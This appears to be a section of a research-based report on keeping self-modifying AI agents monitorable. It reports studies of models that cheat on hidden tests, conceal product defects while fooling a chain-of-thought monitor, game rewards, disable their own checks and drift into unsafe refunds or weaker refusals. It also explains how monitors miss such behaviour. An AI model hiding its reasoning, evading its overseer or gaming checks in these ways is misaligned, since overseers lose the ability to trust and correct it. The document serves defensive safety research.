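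The follow-up also measured two other pressures. Rewarding GPT-OSS-120B for short reasoning lowered its monitorability on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 after 200 steps. This loss is modest, and shorter reasoning may not always have this effect. When Xiong and colleagues varied the maximum response length during training, the score was higher at the shortest limit (0.36) than at the longest (0.29). They measured whether the reasoning revealed the influence of a hint, while the follow-up graded how complete and readable the reasoning was. A builder who wants shorter reasoning should test whether a monitor can still detect the specific violations that matter.

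The other experiment used a method from Haskins and colleagues (2026), who trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents. The documents first taught the model to conceal product defects from customers, then said that a monitor would read its reasoning and that the model would be shut down if the monitor found signs of concealment. None of the documents showed how to disguise reasoning, and nothing rewarded the model for doing so. The resulting model denied a defect in 55.6% of the cases that had one, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of these denials.

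Ordinary training on correct answers is less harmful. Xiong and colleagues cite *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) for the finding that monitorability often rises early in reinforcement learning and later stalls or falls. Their own experiments show the same pattern, with large differences between kinds of training data:

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
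|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, science and instruction-following | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction-following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Some of these gains may come from how the researchers measured them. The more monitorable models paid more attention to the prompt but not to their own reasoning, and the test gives higher scores to reasoning that mentions something planted in the prompt. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability.

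Weight updates can thus raise monitorability or nearly destroy it, depending on what the training rewards. SICA's phrase "clearly inadequate" is right if it means that a builder with only the traces cannot tell whether monitorability has risen or collapsed. In the programming experiment, the traces looked fine, and only the hidden test showed that the model was cheating.

### Selection among prompts and code

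SICA has no training step, but its loop can still favour versions whose cheating the overseer misses. Korbak and colleagues mention a similar effect between training runs, when developers use a monitor to find flaws, fix them and train again. Chen and colleagues describe the same kind of drift in agents that keep locally successful updates, but only as a possible mechanism, and they do not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

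A rough calculation shows how much weaker SICA's selection is than training. At each of its 15 improvement steps, the loop picks the best of all the versions so far. Picking one of k options conveys at most log₂ k bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The 15 choices together convey at most

log₂(1 × 2 × … × 15) ≈ 40 bits.

In their programming experiment, Anwar and colleagues scored 16 attempts per prompt over 1,500 steps. That is at least 24,000 attempts, and each could adjust the weights.

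But this comparison understates what SICA's loop can do, because a capable model reads the detailed results before it writes each change. One sentence in a prompt can alter the reasoning in every later run, and telling the model to think briefly is an easy way to raise the utility score. The experiments on short reasoning changed the weights, so they do not show whether a prompt would reduce monitorability in the same way.

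SICA's agent can also read its overseer's prompt without any training. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether models hide their reasoning once they know that someone is monitoring it. A builder can reduce the risk by preventing the agent from reading the prompt, as well as protecting the prompt from edits.

### Safety that erodes while the weights stay frozen

A reviewer who can read a change may still miss the harm in it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent disabled a check while its weights were frozen and the diff was readable. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that an agent can also become less safe through ordinary improvement. They studied changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow separately, in agents built by other researchers.

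| What changed | What they measured | Before | After | After a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (a 7-billion-weight model trained on its own tasks) | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (coding agent) | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools (eight models) | Unsafe results from making and reusing tools | No comparison | 65.5% | Not tested |
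| Workflow (coding agent) | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The effect sizes are not comparable across all four rows because the tests and models differ. The tools figure averages eight models with 25 test cases each. It has no baseline, so it shows that agents often write insecure tools, but not that they got worse. The memory and workflow rows are stronger evidence because both agents took the same safety test before and after, and refused much less often the second time even though their weights had not changed.

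The agent in the memory row is quite similar to SICA. It worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarised strategies from its past attempts. Nobody had put anything harmful in its memory, but with those strategies in its context, it refused far fewer harmful requests and carried out 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%. Telling the agent to treat memories as references and make its own decision reduced that share to 13.1%.

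In the workflow experiment, an automatic search improved a coding agent over 20 rounds. The winning design made three independent attempts at each task and combined them. The combining step favored detailed answers, and for a harmful request the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. A reviewer who read only the change would probably have approved it because it looks harmless.

Changes to memory can also take effect suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, the agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its rate of unsafe responses had jumped. The models that trained themselves became less safe gradually. Occasional safety tests might catch the gradual decline early but miss the sudden one until many customers had received unwarranted refunds.

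These results are evidence against the idea that frozen weights keep an agent safe, but weaker evidence against SICA's claim, which is about seeing what the agent does. Shao and colleagues traced the refund problem to a particular event by reading the logs, and nobody can read a set of weights that way. They didn't test an overseer, so it is unknown how often one would have caught these failures as they happened.

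Frozen weights keep some tests valid. If a builder measures what the model can do in a single step without writing any reasoning, the result holds until the weights or the rest of the model change. The builder has to repeat tests of the whole agent after any change to the scaffold or the weights.

### Weight changes that a builder may not notice

Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, calls a loop parametric if it updates only the model's weights, non-parametric if it changes only memory, tools or the agent's interface, and mixed if it does both. SICA's code describes a non-parametric loop, but a loop of this kind can become mixed without anyone deciding that it should:

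- The provider may replace the model behind an unchanged name, as Google may have done with Gemini 3 Flash between the peer-preservation tests.
- The agent may switch to another model, or start a round of training through a tool and then call the model it has trained. The original model stays frozen, but the agent no longer uses it for everything.
- The agent may load an adapter, a small set of added weights. Chen and colleagues count adapters among the things an agent can store and reactivate much later.
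- Someone may train the next model on the agent's traces and notes. If these discuss the overseer, they could have an effect like that of the invented documents about monitoring, though nobody has tested this with real traces.

Builders who run the model themselves can compute a fingerprint of the weight files, including any adapters, and check it at the start of each run. Those who rent a model should request a dated version if the provider offers one, limit the agent to approved models, and block its access to training services. Regularly rerunning the overseer's test cases can also reveal a change in its model. If the overseer normally catches 90 of 100 planted violations and one day catches 70, the difference is too large to be chance, and the builder should stop the loop until someone finds the cause. A smaller change could go unnoticed for weeks.

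### What a system that trains its own model needs in addition

The experiments on training suggest keeping the overseer's verdicts, and any other judgement of how the reasoning looks, out of the reward. Before training starts, builders should look for ways to earn the task reward by cheating. They should also keep documents about the overseer out of the training data. Even with these precautions, training puts some pressure on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewarding attractive answers can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

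Builders also need to measure monitorability at every checkpoint they might use. To do this, they need evidence of whether the model cheated that doesn't come from the overseer, such as the hidden test in the programming experiment. If they relied on the overseer, a model that had learned to fool it would appear to have stopped cheating. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training, though they would let a developer accept a small drop in exchange for a large improvement in the model's behaviour.

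If a model's written reasoning might no longer be informative, the developer has to know what the model could do without it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes that developers show that a model cannot cause a catastrophe through computation it never writes down. For a coding agent, a developer could turn off the written reasoning and test whether the model can still escape a sandbox or plant a hidden flaw. If it can, reading the reasoning is not enough to rule out those acts, and the developer has to rely on permissions and on records of what ran.

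A builder who can train a model can also read its internal activations. Anwar and colleagues tested whether a simple activation probe and two language models that read the chain of thought could predict, from a partial chain of thought, whether the final response would be safe. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe responses) was 71.4%, while the language models scored 60.5% and 63.8%. The probe also scored highest on the other two benchmarks. Each weight update changes the activations, so the builder must retest the probe and probably retrain it.

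The updated model can also serve as an extra overseer of itself. A monitor that predicts outputs with the agent's own model has no information gap, as defined in the earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to write hidden messages was its own best monitor. But this monitor can still misjudge what it decodes, so it would work best alongside an overseer that uses a different model.

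#### Training a model to be monitorable again

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues try to repair damaged reasoning with further training. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, each followed by an output. The chain of thought z and its output o then earn the reward

r = (1/|o|) × [ log π(o | x, z) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(o | x, zₖ) ) ],

where |o| is the length of the output and π(o | x, z) is the probability that the model would write o after reasoning z. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the average chain of thought for the same prompt.

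Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of three others. The average over all four is 0.35, so the bracket is log(0.8/0.35) ≈ 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reasoning would make no difference and the reward would be zero.

The method needs no examples of misbehaviour or verdicts from a monitor, so the model does not learn from it which monitor to evade. It focuses on the least informative chains of thought. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

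The researchers applied this to the checkpoint whose cheating the monitor almost never caught:

| Model | Tasks with cheating | Correct solutions | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Repaired with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, unnoticed cheating fell from about 85 to about 17 in every 100 tasks, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating, so the repaired model is far from safe to leave to an overseer. The model that had learned to deny product defects recovered more fully, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Researchers gave both models their faults on purpose, and it is unknown whether the method would repair damage that arose by itself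 in a stronger agent.

A self-modifying agent might also learn how the reward works by reading the training code. The earlier paper tested a version of this risk by telling GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought that stated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. A judge model found deliberate attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of cases, and the researchers conclude that current models do not seem to exploit it. The repetition is harmless, but it shows that a description of the reward can change what the model writes. The training code and its reward should therefore be in the protected part, where the agent cannot read them.

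Finally, a builder needs to save the model's weights with the rest of each version. Restoring the old weights undoes what the model learned from a bad note during training, but the builder also has to remove the note from the training data, or the model could learn the same thing again in the next round.
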